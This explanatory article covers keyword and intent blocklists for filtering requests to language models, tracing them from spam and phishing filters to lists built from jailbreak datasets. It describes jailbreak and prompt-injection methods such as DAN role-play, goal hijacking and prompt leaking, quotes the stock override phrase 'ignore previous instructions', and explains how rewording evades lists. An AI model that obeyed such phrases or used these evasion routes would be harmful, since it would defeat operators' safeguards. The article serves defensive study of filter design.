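# Keyword and intent lists for blocking disallowed requests to language models: how they are built from jailbreak data and why they fail

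## What a keyword or intent filter does

A keyword filter is a program that checks text against a stored list of words, phrases or patterns, usually called a blocklist, and stops the text if it finds a match. Companies that run chatbots put these filters in front of large language models, the systems that write the chatbots' answers, so that some requests never reach the model. An intent filter works the same way, but its list, called an intent list, contains actions on objects, such as bypassing security, instead of strings of text. The idea of checking text against a list is older than chatbots and comes from email filtering. The large cloud companies still offer blocklists with their AI services.

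Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, so a list is rarely the only safeguard. But it is the simplest, and anyone who has the list can predict what the filter will do.

### Where the filter sits

A company that runs a help chatbot for home networking might put the phrase "bypass security" on its blocklist. When a user types "How do I bypass security on this router?", the application sends the text to the filter before the model. The filter finds the matching phrase and returns a refusal, and the model never runs. On Microsoft's Foundry service, which hosts models for other companies' applications, the application receives the refusal as an error message. The message identifies the blocklist that matched and includes advice to modify the prompt and retry, which helps dishonest users as much as honest ones.

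If the user had asked how to change the router's password, no entry would have matched and the model would have answered. A second list can check the model's output. On Microsoft's service, the output stops when it matches an entry.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks, sort filters by position: before the model, inside it while it computes, or after it. A list needs text to match, so it can stand only before or after. The place before the model is the cheaper one, because a blocked request uses no model time, but there the filter has to judge from a question what the answer would contain. The survey also sets out what it takes to beat the whole arrangement. Let P be the prompt, R the model's answer and G the harmful objective. With a filter on the input, an attack succeeds only if

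Assess(filter, P) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = true.

A jailbreak succeeds only if the filter lets the prompt through and the model, despite its training to refuse, produces the harmful answer.

### Three kinds of entry

The simplest entry is an exact string. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a filter of this type, which allows up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The entry "bypass security" matches only those two words side by side, so a user who writes "bypass the security" avoids the match, probably without meaning to.

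A regular expression is a formal pattern that describes a family of strings. One for the same idea might read

`bypass(es|ed|ing)?\s+(the\s+)?security`

where the question marks make the verb ending and the word "the" optional and `\s+` stands for any run of spaces. This single entry covers eight phrases, from "bypass security" to "bypassing the security". Microsoft lets customers mark each entry as an exact string or a regular expression, and allows 1,000 characters per entry. A patient author can pack a great deal into 1,000 characters, but only the variations that the author thought of.

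An intent filter matches verb–object pairs instead of strings. Each pair consists of a verb and its direct object, such as (bypass, security). To find the pair in a request, the filter uses a dependency parse, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "She bypassed the security", a parser links "she" to "bypassed" as its subject, "security" to "bypassed" as its direct object, and "the" to "security" as its determiner. "Bypassed", the root of the sentence, depends on no other word. The filter then reduces the verb and direct object to their lemmas, or dictionary forms ("bypass" is the lemma of both "bypassed" and "bypassing"), and looks the pair up in the intent list.

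Kim, Song and colleagues used such pairs to detect scams in *Scam Detection Assistant*. Their program reduces the command "Please reset the router" to (reset, router) and compares the pair with a list of forbidden operations. They argue that sentences with the same meaning but different grammar reduce to the same pair, so a compact list can cover every forbidden operation with the help of lemmas and synonyms. The reduction also discards information, including negation, so "Please do not reset the router" produces the same pair.

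Five invented requests show how the three entries for "bypass security" come apart:

| Request | Exact string | Regular expression | Verb–object pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bypass security on this router? | match | match | match |
| How do I bypass the security of this router? | no match | match | match |
| Show me a way of bypassing the router's security. | no match | no match | match |
| How do I get past the login page of this router? | no match | no match | no match |
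| How do burglars bypass security in shops like mine? | match | match | match |

The fourth request asks for much the same thing as the first three, but no entry matches it. The list's author could add one, and then another for the next wording. The fifth request comes from a shopkeeper who wants better locks, and every entry blocks it. Matching pairs instead of strings catches more requests, but it still doesn't distinguish the burglar from the shopkeeper.

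### The goal of a request and the wording of an attack

Every entry so far names a goal that the operator does not want the model to help with. "Bypass the security of this router" states such a goal, however politely the user phrases it. The operator decides which goals to disallow, and these need not be dangerous. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the ride-hailing company Uber whose blocklist can include harmless requests outside a chatbot's job.

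"Ignore previous instructions" is a different sort of entry because it names no goal. People write it to weaken the safeguards so that some other request gets through. The phrase is used in both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that tries to replace the instructions an application has given its model. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* gives the example of remoteli.io's Twitter bot, which ran on ChatGPT. Users tweeted at it about remote work, told it to ignore its instructions, and got it to make outlandish claims, such as that it was to blame for the 1986 Challenger disaster. No sensible list of forbidden goals would have included that, so a filter could have recognized the attack only by its wording.

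Lists of attack wording range from a few patterns to thousands of phrases. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a filter with entries such as "ignore previous instructions" and the single word "jailbreak". *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which tested filters on legal contracts, used five regular expressions as its baseline. The researchers wrote them in advance, drawing on phrasings published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and others. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter with 93 regular expressions, including 19 for direct injection, 16 for jailbreaks and 14 for attempts to make a model reveal its instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which searched the open web for injections, researchers took phrases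 from earlier work and varied their verbs, targets and identities to produce a list of 3,963. Those phrases are variations on a few ideas: overriding the instructions, changing the model's role and extracting confidential information.

A list of goals misses people who name the goal in other words, and it blocks people who have a good reason to name it. A list of attack phrases misses any disallowed request made plainly, such as the question about the router, which contains nothing on the list. An attacker can also easily drop a stock phrase, since it is only a means to the goal. The goal itself is harder to drop, because the model can't answer a request that doesn't convey it in some form.

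Keyword and intent filters also differ in their false alarms. A list of attack phrases will flag a student who asks what "ignore previous instructions" means, or a security team that pastes in an example. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a safeguard in which a language model judges intent. It instructs the model to look for the real intent, since harmful and harmless requests may both contain the patterns that attackers commonly use.

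Some words belong to both lists. The 93-pattern filter treats "bypass", like "ignore" and "override", as a sign that someone is trying to control the model, but in the router question the word describes what the user wants to do to a router. The same filter discounts weak signals when words such as "debug", "fix" or "explain" appear. This prevents some false alarms for programmers, but attackers can use those words too. AWS's product has separate settings for denied topics, prompt attacks and exact words.

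### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose that testers send a chatbot 200 disallowed requests, all of them written as attacks, and 1,000 legitimate ones, with these results:

| | Sent | Stopped by the filter | Refused by the model | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests | 200 | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 970 |

The block rate, also called recall, is the share of disallowed requests that the filter stops, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it stops, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a disallowed answer, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The filter let through 50 attacks, or 25%, but the model itself refused 30 of them. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when the list is poor. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that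 passes the filter separately.

Hong, Wu and colleagues surveyed 272 studies collected up to May 2026 and ran their own experiments for *SoK*. They treat an attack success rate as the result of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge that decides which answers count as harmful, so changing any of these can change the rate. In their experiments, the rate was sometimes low only because the model failed to carry out an altered request, not because the safeguards worked.

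Even with the small false positive rate in the table, the filter may block more legitimate requests than disallowed ones. If one request in a thousand is disallowed, this filter stops 750 disallowed requests and 19,980 legitimate ones out of every million.

Real tests measure the same quantities. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured how well model-based safeguards catch instructions that an attacker has planted in a security-monitoring system's records. A language model with a plain classification prompt caught 25% of 200 attacks and raised no false alarms. With the default checks of NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, the block rate rose to 94.5% (189 of 200), but one benign record (0.1%) was also blocked.

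### Why people use lists

The better detection in the same test raised the median wait from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, mostly because a record that passed the checks needed three model calls in a row. Other designs are much faster, but looking up a phrase needs no model call. Delay matters most where the check has to finish before anything else starts. Pal and colleagues explain that at Uber, the filter must approve a request before the chatbot starts work and approve the answer before the customer sees it, so the customer waits for both checks.

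When there is enough text to search, cost decides the choice between keywords and trained detectors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used keywords to search more than 1.2 billion web pages because trained detectors were judged too expensive at that scale.

Lists are also predictable and easy to inspect. The same text checked against the same list always gives the same result, and a reviewer can read five patterns, or even 93, in an afternoon. When an entry matches, Microsoft's Content Safety service returns that entry. If customers complain that a chatbot refuses questions about nosebleeds, the operator can find the word "bleed" on the list and delete it without retraining a model. New entries take effect quickly, usually within five minutes on that service. The operator can also have a match end the analysis without running the slower classifiers.

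Vendors make modest claims for keyword lists. Microsoft tells customers that its default classifiers are enough for most moderation and presents blocklists as a way to add their own terms. AWS suggests listing profanity and competitors' names. A list suits a competitor's name because the customer wants to block the name itself, but it suits an intent less well because an intent has no fixed name.

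Pal and colleagues divide Q, the set of all possible requests, into Q_allow and Q_block, and observe that nobody can write out either part, because language offers an effectively unlimited number of ways to say things. Disallowed requests therefore can't be listed one at a time, but a list can still be useful because a single entry, such as (bypass, security), matches an unlimited number of sentences. If M(e) is the set of requests that an entry e matches, a list of n entries blocks everything in M(e₁) ∪ … ∪ M(eₙ). The block rate depends on how much of Q_block, as people actually phrase it, falls inside that union, and the false positive rate depends on how much of Q_allow does. It is therefore an empirical question how much of an intent a finite list can capture before it blocks too many people who meant no harm, and how much of that coverage remains once someone starts rewording requests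 to get around it.

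## From banned words to verb–object pairs in email and chat filters, to 2018

Email and chat operators were using word lists in the 1990s, and soon found that the lists blocked harmless text and could be evaded by small changes in spelling. In 1996 Doug Blackie tried to sign up with AOL, then a large internet provider, and gave his home town as Scunthorpe. AOL's indecency filter refused the name because it contains an obscene word. After discussions with AOL's staff in Dublin, he found that the filter would accept "Sconthorpe", according to RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter about computer failures.

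*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes spammers replacing the letter "o" in an obscene word with a zero to evade simple filters. Graham had spent about six months writing rules to catch spam. The easy rules worked well, and the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules caught more innocent mail. He did better by counting every word in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, so that the innocent words in an email could outweigh the suspicious ones. He also suggested counting pairs of words. "Offers" was a strong sign of spam in his mail, but he expected "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to be a sign of innocence.

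Chat was even harder to filter. In 1996 Disney was planning an online world for children, as one of its consultants recalled in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat* (2007). Disney required that no child be harassed, even without the child knowing it. According to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)*, the consultants already knew that text filters couldn't meet this standard, and they advised leaving chat out. Someone at Disney then proposed letting children build sentences from a small vocabulary of safe words, but Disney's project manager immediately objected that this wouldn't work either. Both methods check words one at a time, but people can harass each other using ordinary words.

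### Reducing a command to a verb and its object

Ian Harris, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, worked on filters for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender such as a bank, are a common form. Bhakta and Harris (2015), in *Semantic analysis of dialogs to detect social engineering attacks*, checked each line of an attacker's conversation against a list of forbidden topics. By 2018 Harris and a larger group had moved from topics to verb–object pairs, and he presented their system that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The program looks up "send money", for example, as the pair (send, money) (UC Irvine, *Professor Harris Presents Tool to Detect Social Engineering Attacks at Black Hat*, 2018).

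In *Catch me, Yes we can!*, the paper that accompanied the talk, Kim, Song and colleagues assume that an attacker must eventually either ask a question whose answer is private or tell the victim to do something forbidden. Their program therefore splits a message into sentences, parses each one, and ignores everything except questions and commands.

Questions go to a modified question-answering program whose database contains only private facts, so any question it can answer must concern something private. The filter recognizes a command by its form: a sentence that opens with a verb ("Open the door"), "please" followed by a verb, "you" followed by a word such as "should", or an expression of desire such as "I want you to come in". It then looks up the command's verb–object pair in the intent list, and one match marks the whole message as an attack.

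An operator could write the list by hand. A bank, the team suggests, would include (give, combination). For general use they drew the pairs from data, and they used phishing emails because, as Harris told Dark Reading's *Natural Language Processing Fights Social Engineers*, examples of other attacks are hard to get. They extracted every pair from the commands in 100,000 phishing emails and in 100,000 emails from the Enron corpus, a public collection of mail from the collapsed energy company. They then scored each pair with TF-IDF, a statistic that multiplies how often the pair occurs in the phishing mail by how rare it is elsewhere:

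score(pair) = TF(pair in phishing mail) × IDF(pair in Enron mail)

The 508 pairs that scored above 0.45 went on the list. Synonyms and lemmas then widened it to 1,709.

A pair can score high even if it often appears in ordinary email. In the usual version of the statistic, the rarity term is log(N/n), where N is the number of ordinary emails and n is the number that contain the pair. If N is 100,000 and the logarithm is to base 10, a pair found in 10 ordinary emails scores 4 for rarity, and a pair found in 1,000 scores 2. The second pair is a hundred times more common in ordinary email, but it needs only twice the frequency in phishing email to reach the same total score.

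### The test and its errors

Kim and colleagues used 100,000 phishing emails to build the program and tested it on another 87,048, along with an equal number of emails from Enron. Dark Reading reported a test on more than 187,000 phishing and non-phishing emails, but that is the size of the phishing collection alone. The program caught 56,616 of the phishing emails in the test (a block rate of 65%) and flagged 14,168 of the Enron emails (a false positive rate of 16.3%). These results cover the whole program, including the analysis of questions, and the team gives no separate figures for the pair list.

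They also report that 80% of the alarms were correct, but half of the test mail was phishing. If one email in a hundred were phishing, the same program would raise about 25 false alarms for every phishing email it caught.

The team read 100 of the missed emails to see why the program had missed them. In 79, the attacker hadn't yet asked for anything forbidden. One came from a supposed gold dealer in Ghana who described his product and invited the reader to call or reply. Kim and colleagues argue that the program would still catch such people later, because they must eventually make their real request. That is plausible, but a test on single emails can't confirm it, and the gold dealer might well make his request over the phone. The team designed the program to work on transcribed calls too, and their 2019 paper aimed it at phone and chat scams. But they had no public collection of such scams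 to test it on, and they reported the same email results again.

The false alarms point to a more serious problem with the pair list itself. Of 100 that the team examined, 97% came from commands whose pairs were on the list, such as (call, me) and (pay, [a number]), which are common in ordinary email as well as in scams. Kim and colleagues concede that a verb and its direct object may not be enough to summarize a command. They propose adding context such as the indirect object, which would distinguish paying a supplier from paying a stranger if the program knew which was which. A higher threshold would remove some of the everyday pairs, but they think it might also let more attacks through.

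### Some verbs separate honest mail from phishing

Park and Taylor (2015) had already given a reason to expect this trouble in *Using Syntactic Features for Phishing Detection*. They asked whether phishers and ordinary correspondents use the same verbs with different subjects and objects. They chose eight verbs that are frequent in phishing and compared their subjects and objects in 2,856 phishing emails from a set gathered in 2005, another 25,706 from September 2014, and 3,828 legitimate emails from Enron.

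For each verb they counted how often each object occurred in each collection. They then compared the counts by cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the counts of the same object in two collections. The result is 0 if the collections share no objects and 1 if every object occurs in the same proportion in both. A list works better when the result is low between phishing and legitimate mail. It also works better when the result is high between old and new phishing, because its entries then stay useful.

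| Verb | 2005 phishing and Enron | 2014 phishing and Enron | 2005 and 2014 phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| access | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| click | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| confirm | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| enter | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| follow | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| protect | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| update | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| use | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Park and Taylor conclude that the value of verb–object pairs for detecting phishing depends on the verb. "Confirm" works best because phishers asked people to confirm an identity or account information, while people at Enron mostly confirmed things like meetings. "Click" works worst because everyone asks people to click links. An entry such as (confirm, identity) is therefore worth including, while (click, link) is nearly useless. Whoever writes a pair list has to check every entry against honest text, because the grammar alone doesn't make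 a pair suspicious. Kim and colleagues checked their first 508 pairs this way, but they describe no such check for the roughly 1,200 they added through synonyms.

Grammatical subjects were less helpful for telling phishing from honest mail, because for most of the verbs the subject was usually "you" in both. "Confirm" was again an exception. Phishers wrote that "you" must confirm something, while the most common subject in the Enron emails was "I". A verb–object pair leaves out the subject and so loses this difference, although a program that looks only at commands recovers part of it.

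Even the low figures need careful interpretation. A single stock sentence about someone gaining access to the reader's account supplied 330 of the 597 uses of "access" in the 2014 phishing mail, so the verb may not separate the collections as well as it seems to. The 2005 phishing collection had a different stock sentence, so the two phishing collections barely resemble each other on this verb. A list drawn from the older collection would have contained (access, form), but the later phishers mostly wrote about accessing information. The most common object of "update" also changed, from "records" to "information".

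The choice of legitimate mail matters just as much. In the 2014 phishing mail, the most common object of "follow" was "us", from the sentence "Follow us on Twitter". Enron collapsed before Twitter existed, so a method that favours pairs common in recent phishing and rare in Enron's mail would favour (follow, us), which shows only that an email is recent. Kim and colleagues ran the same risk when they compared scam collections accessed in 2017 with Enron's mail. And a bank that does need its customers to confirm their identity will use the same pair as the people impersonating it.

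### Widening the list with a dictionary

The obvious way to catch attackers who change their wording is to add synonyms to the filter. In 2013, Verma and Hossain tried to do this systematically in *Semantic Feature Selection for Text with Application to Phishing Email Detection*, using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and links general terms to more specific ones.

Their main rule looks for two things in the same email. The first is "your" followed by something the reader owns, such as "your paypal account". The second is a word that urges action, such as "click", in a sentence with a link or a word like "website". To choose the phrases after "your", they kept those whose frequency differed significantly between phishing and legitimate mail and gave each phrase b a weight:

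w(b) = (p_b − l_b) / p_b

where p_b is the percentage of phishing emails that contain the phrase and l_b the percentage of legitimate ones. A phrase in 20% of phishing emails and 1% of legitimate ones gets 0.95. A phrase in 80% and 61% gets only 0.24, although the gap is the same 19 points. Phrases that honest people also use therefore score badly, however popular they are with phishers. A second rule catches emails that contain a link and whose text has little to do with their subject line.

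Verma and Hossain built four versions of the classifier and tested them on 1,365 phishing emails and 3,000 legitimate emails from Enron inboxes:

| Version | Block rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 92.88% | 4.96% |
| With parts of speech | 92.01% | 4.88% |
| With word senses | 94.8% | 2.16% |
| With WordNet's related words | 95.02% | 2.24% |

The biggest improvement came from word senses, which let the program distinguish a bank account from someone's account of an event. Adding related words from WordNet caught about three more phishing emails and wrongly flagged about two more legitimate ones. In the final version, the rule about possessions and actions alone caught 75.8% of the phishing emails and flagged 0.57% of the legitimate ones. That second rate is probably low because the rule requires two signs at once, whereas Kim and colleagues' program required only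 one pair, though the two groups used different phishing mail. *Detecting Asks in Social Engineering Attacks* (2020) later reported better detection from combining linguistic classes with contextual clues such as links.

The 95% needs some discounting. Verma and Hossain count 42 emails as caught because another program had already marked them as spam in the header. Their phishing emails also came from the same 2005 collection that Park and Taylor used. Park and Taylor cut it from 4,558 emails to 2,856 by removing duplicates and messages in other languages. Verma and Hossain don't mention removing duplicates before randomly splitting the collection into 70% for choosing features and 30% for testing, so some of the test emails were probably copies of emails used to choose the features.

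They also claim that WordNet makes the classifier robust against adaptive attackers. They argue that a phisher who wanted to avoid every listed word and all related words would have to search WordNet and then a richer thesaurus, and that the resulting email would sound "artificial, pedantic and stilted", so fewer people would fall for it and the effort wouldn't be worthwhile.

They never tested this by rewriting emails to get past the classifier, and the people who wrote the test emails had never encountered it. The small gain from WordNet on unaltered mail doesn't settle the question, since related words should help most when a sender avoids the original ones. But the rules suggest an easier way to evade them than swapping in synonyms. The main rule needs the word "your", which 15.3% of the phishing emails they analysed already lacked. A phisher could write "the account you hold with us",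 which is normal wording for a bank. The second rule might still catch that email, but only if its text strayed from its subject line. The argument about stilted prose applies to replacing words one by one, but a phisher can also change the grammar.

### From email to prompts

Much of this work also applies to chatbots. Their operators can collect attacks, extract the pairs that recur, discard those that are common in honest text and add synonyms. Many prompts are commands, which Kim and colleagues' pair list handles, but many others are questions, so a pair filter for prompts has to parse both. Kim and colleagues' program would send "How do I bypass security on this router?" to its database of private facts without looking up (bypass, security) in the pair list.

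The attacker's position changes more. A phisher has to get past the filter and then persuade a person, in language that the person finds natural. Graham saw this as an advantage for the filter. Spammers wrote exciting sales pitches because those brought replies, though he put even their response rate at no more than 15 per million. If a filter forced them to write blandly, they would lose customers even when their mail arrived. Verma and Hossain's argument about stilted prose also depends on a human reader.

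A prompt only has to be intelligible to a model, so the user can phrase the request in clumsy synonyms or disguise its characters, although the model may still refuse it.

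## How lists came to be built from jailbreak data, from 2022

In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro attacked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by telling it to ignore its previous prompt and giving it a new task. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) describes how this trick is used for goal hijacking, where the model drops its task and prints a phrase the attacker chose, and for prompt leaking, where it prints its developer's instructions. Bloggers were also posting similar attacks in 2022, and the name "prompt injection" comes from them.

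Both attacks can open with the same few words, so a developer can hope to stop both by listing those words. The developer can make this list without data by guessing what attackers will write.

### Lists written from guesswork

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a reference for developers, provides four regular expressions and a separate set of words for fuzzy matching, which also matches misspellings. One of the expressions has optional parts, so it matches four phrases.

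A template produces many more phrases. Suppose a developer writes down six verbs (ignore, disregard, forget, skip, override, overlook), four adjectives (previous, prior, earlier, above) and five nouns (instructions, rules, prompts, messages, guidelines). Taking one word of each type gives 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 phrases. Allowing "all", "the" or nothing before the adjective raises the total to 360, and a seventh verb adds another 60. The list of 3,963 phrases for searching the open web grew in much the same way.

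These totals make a list look more thorough than it is. All 360 phrases express one idea in one grammatical form, and a user who writes that the earlier rules no longer apply avoids them all. The list also blocks someone who pastes the wrong text into a chat and then writes "forget the earlier messages".

Developers still write short lists by hand. Open Identity Platform (2026), a project that publishes gateway software, describes a filter with seven keywords: "ignore", "previous", "instructions", "system", "prompt", "developer" and "bypass". The first three come from the stock phrase "ignore previous instructions". The filter compares each word of four or more letters with the keywords, so that it can recognize them even if someone has scrambled their letters.

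Hong and colleagues used an even shorter list when they compared nine defences for their 2026 survey. Their input filter removes the words "bomb" and "kill", and only in lower case. By default, it first withholds any prompt that contains none of a set of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and most honest questions contain none. On six commercial models, the filter cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 9.9%, while accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 69 percentage points. Because of the default step, neither figure is good evidence about keyword lists.

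Guesswork also fails when an attack has no typical wording. Rao and colleagues imagine an application that translates English into Spanish. A user types an English sentence asking for the word "Hello" in Hindi. The application should translate that sentence into Spanish. If the model answers in Hindi, the user has replaced the developer's instructions without using any suspicious words. Rao and colleagues sort attack techniques into five levels, from altered letters to role-play. Telling a model to ignore its instructions is just one technique at one of those levels.

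### Collections of goals and collections of wording

List builders can collect what attackers have written instead of guessing. Rao and colleagues classify attacks separately by technique and by intent, and the collections can be divided the same way, since some supply attack wording and others supply goals.

A prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now") spread on Reddit in 2022. People used it to ask the model to play a character with no restrictions, and they could attach almost any request to it. Shen and colleagues collected such prompts from the places where users shared them, and named their paper after DAN. AdvBench and HarmBench instead contain harmful requests that researchers wrote to test whether models would refuse, so most are a single plain sentence.

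*Palisade* (Kokkula, Aashishkumar and colleagues, 2024) used a public set of 546 prompts, each labeled as containing an injection or not. Rao and colleagues generated their own attacks by filling in templates for four tasks.

In 2026 the largest public collection is JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled from earlier work. It holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 ordinary prompts from 14. One column marks whether a prompt uses an evasion tactic or states a harmful request plainly, so anyone building a list can separate the two. For the first three collections in this table, the size is the number of prompts that JailbreakDB retains:

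| Collection | Size | Origin | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 1,398 | Prompts that users shared | Mostly attack wording |
| AdvBench | 515 | Requests that researchers wrote | Goals |
| HarmBench | 411 | Requests that researchers wrote | Goals |
| Rao and colleagues | 3,700 | Templates | Mostly attack wording |
| Set used for Palisade | 546, some harmless | Public repository | Mostly attack wording |

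In JailbreakDB, prompts from Do Anything Now have an average length of 2,681, apparently in characters, compared with 73 for those from AdvBench. When a prompt is 37 times as long as the request it contains, nearly every phrase that a program extracts will come from the wrapper, the text that surrounds the request to get it past the safeguards.

JailbreakDB is also less varied than its size suggests. Four sources supply about 81% of its jailbreak prompts, while Do Anything Now supplies 0.3%. More than half come from three sources that generate attacks automatically, including Rao and colleagues' work, which accounts for 40,245 prompts, and FuzzLLM, a system for finding weaknesses in models. A list built from raw counts would therefore reflect the output of a few programs more than what people type into chatbots.

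### From prompts to entries

Suppose an operator wants to build an intent list from 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 ordinary prompts. The operator first deletes duplicates, because a prompt that people have copied 30 times is evidence of only one attack. Exact copies are easy to find, but this step misses prompts made from the same template, because each contains a different request.

JailbreakDB includes 125,494 prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that places requests inside a few hand-made scenarios, such as completing a table or a Python script. A phrase that occurred in all of these prompts and nowhere else would appear in 28% of the database's jailbreaks and look like standard jailbreak wording. If the operator instead averaged the phrase's rate in each of the 48 sources, the figure would drop to 2%. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across sources when testing defences, which also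 makes sense when building them.

The operator then separates each goal from its wrapper. For attacks made from templates, a program can record where it inserted the request. For prompts from forums, a person or a model has to find the request and mark it. If the operator skips this step, irrelevant parts of the wrapper can end up in the list. One attack that a model generated for *Rapid Response*, a 2024 study of fast defences, hides its requests in Python code that also calculates the area of a rectangle, so (calculate, area) would become a candidate for the intent list.

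Next, a program reduces words to their lemmas and extracts verb–object pairs as candidates. This works poorly for attack wording, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes (ignore, instruction), which also matches a question about what happens if you ignore the washing instructions on a jumper. Short phrases work better for wrappers. In both cases, the program should count how many prompts contain a candidate, not how many times it occurs, so that one repetitive prompt can't create an entry on its own.

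Each candidate then needs comparing with ordinary prompts. A log-odds ratio does this well. If a of the A jailbreaks contain a pair, and b of the B ordinary prompts do, then

log-odds ratio = ln[(a + 0.5) / (A − a + 0.5)] − ln[(b + 0.5) / (B − b + 0.5)]

The first term is the logarithm of the odds that a jailbreak contains the pair, and the second is the same for an ordinary prompt. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the result finite when a count is zero. With invented counts for three pairs:

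| Pair | Jailbreaks (of 1,000) | Ordinary prompts (of 10,000) | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bypass, security) | 40 | 2 | 5.1 |
| (write, story) | 120 | 900 | 0.3 |
| A pair seen once | 1 | 0 | 3.4 |

The odds of finding the pair (bypass, security) are about 169 times as high in a jailbreak as in an ordinary prompt. For (write, story), they are only 1.4 times as high. Attackers often frame requests as fiction, so (write, story) is three times as common among the jailbreaks as (bypass, security), but many ordinary users also ask for stories.

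TF-IDF, which Kim and colleagues used to choose their phishing pairs, would barely separate (bypass, security) from (write, story). If each pair occurs once per prompt and the logarithm is to base 10, the first scores 40 × log(10,000/2) = 148 and the second scores 120 × log(10,000/900) = 125. The log-odds ratio avoids this because it compares rates directly.

### Choosing a threshold and checking the result

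A threshold of 3 admits pairs whose odds are at least 20 times as high in jailbreaks. It also admits the third pair in the table on the strength of a single prompt. The operator can guard against this by working out how uncertain each ratio is. The standard error is roughly

√[1/(a + 0.5) + 1/(A − a + 0.5) + 1/(b + 0.5) + 1/(B − b + 0.5)]

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the ratio. For (bypass, security), the interval runs from 3.8 to 6.4. For the pair seen once, it runs from 0.2 to 6.6, which is almost no information. If the whole interval must lie above 3, the first pair goes on the list and the third stays off until more examples turn up.

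Even a good entry, such as the pair (bypass, security), catches only 4% of these jailbreaks, so the list needs many entries, and their false positives add up. That pair matches only 0.02% of ordinary prompts, but 500 entries with the same error rate could block up to 10% of them if no two matched the same prompt. The operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate of the whole list, because the total can be too high even when the threshold for each entry is sensible.

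Adding synonyms makes this worse. Five verbs like "bypass" and four nouns like "security" give 20 pairs, and some of these, such as (disable, alarm), appear in everyday requests, like one about turning off a smoke alarm. Operators add synonyms to cover wording that the jailbreak data lacks, so many of the new pairs will have no jailbreak count to compare, which makes them hard to check. The operator must either accept these pairs because a dictionary lists the words as synonyms or leave them out.

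At that point someone should read the list, because the statistics can show only that a pair is typical of the collected attacks, not that it names anything the operator wants to disallow. A reviewer will see at once that (calculate, area) doesn't belong. A reviewer who knows the product will also notice that (bypass, security) is a poor entry for a company that sells penetration tests, whatever its score.

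A fair test uses attacks that were not used to build the list. Splitting the prompts at random isn't enough, because prompts from the same template can end up in both the building set and the test set, and the list will match the test prompts on their shared wording. Holding back entire families of attack, such as all the role-play prompts, better shows how the list will handle a new kind of attack. Hong and colleagues advise reporting results for each source along with their unweighted average, so that good results on a large, easy source don't hide failure on several small ones.

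The operator then maintains the list by adding entries from new attacks and repeating the comparison with recent ordinary prompts, because those change too. Old entries also need to be removed, since a phrase that attackers haven't used for two years can still block honest people.

### Palisade's word lists

Kokkula and colleagues took only some of these steps when they built Palisade, a prompt injection detector with three layers, the first of which uses word lists. They kept only the English prompts from their set of 546, removed special characters and extra spaces, and extracted every noun, verb and adjective from the prompts that contained injections.

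They then chose nouns, verbs and adjectives that are common in injections as seed words, and compared each extracted word with them. To do this, they used word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings based on the words that appear near them) and cosine similarity, the same measure that Park and Taylor applied to the objects of verbs. Words above a similarity threshold went onto one of three lists.

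To judge a new prompt, the program looks up its words in the lists and calculates a score from the distance between the verb, the adjective and the noun it finds. This is in effect the verb–adjective–noun template again, but with the slots filled from data and some freedom in how far apart the words can be. "Ignore all of your previous instructions" should still score well, even though "all of your" separates the verb from the adjective and noun. The paper doesn't make clear how the distance is measured, which is an important detail. It describes finding each word's index by checking the word against the lists, but a word's position in a list is unrelated to how close it is to other words in the prompt.

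Kokkula and colleagues' word lists missed more injections than they expected. They attribute this to deriving the rules from a single dataset, whereas their second layer, a trained classifier, could recognize patterns that weren't in the dataset word for word. The classifier was the most accurate of the three layers.

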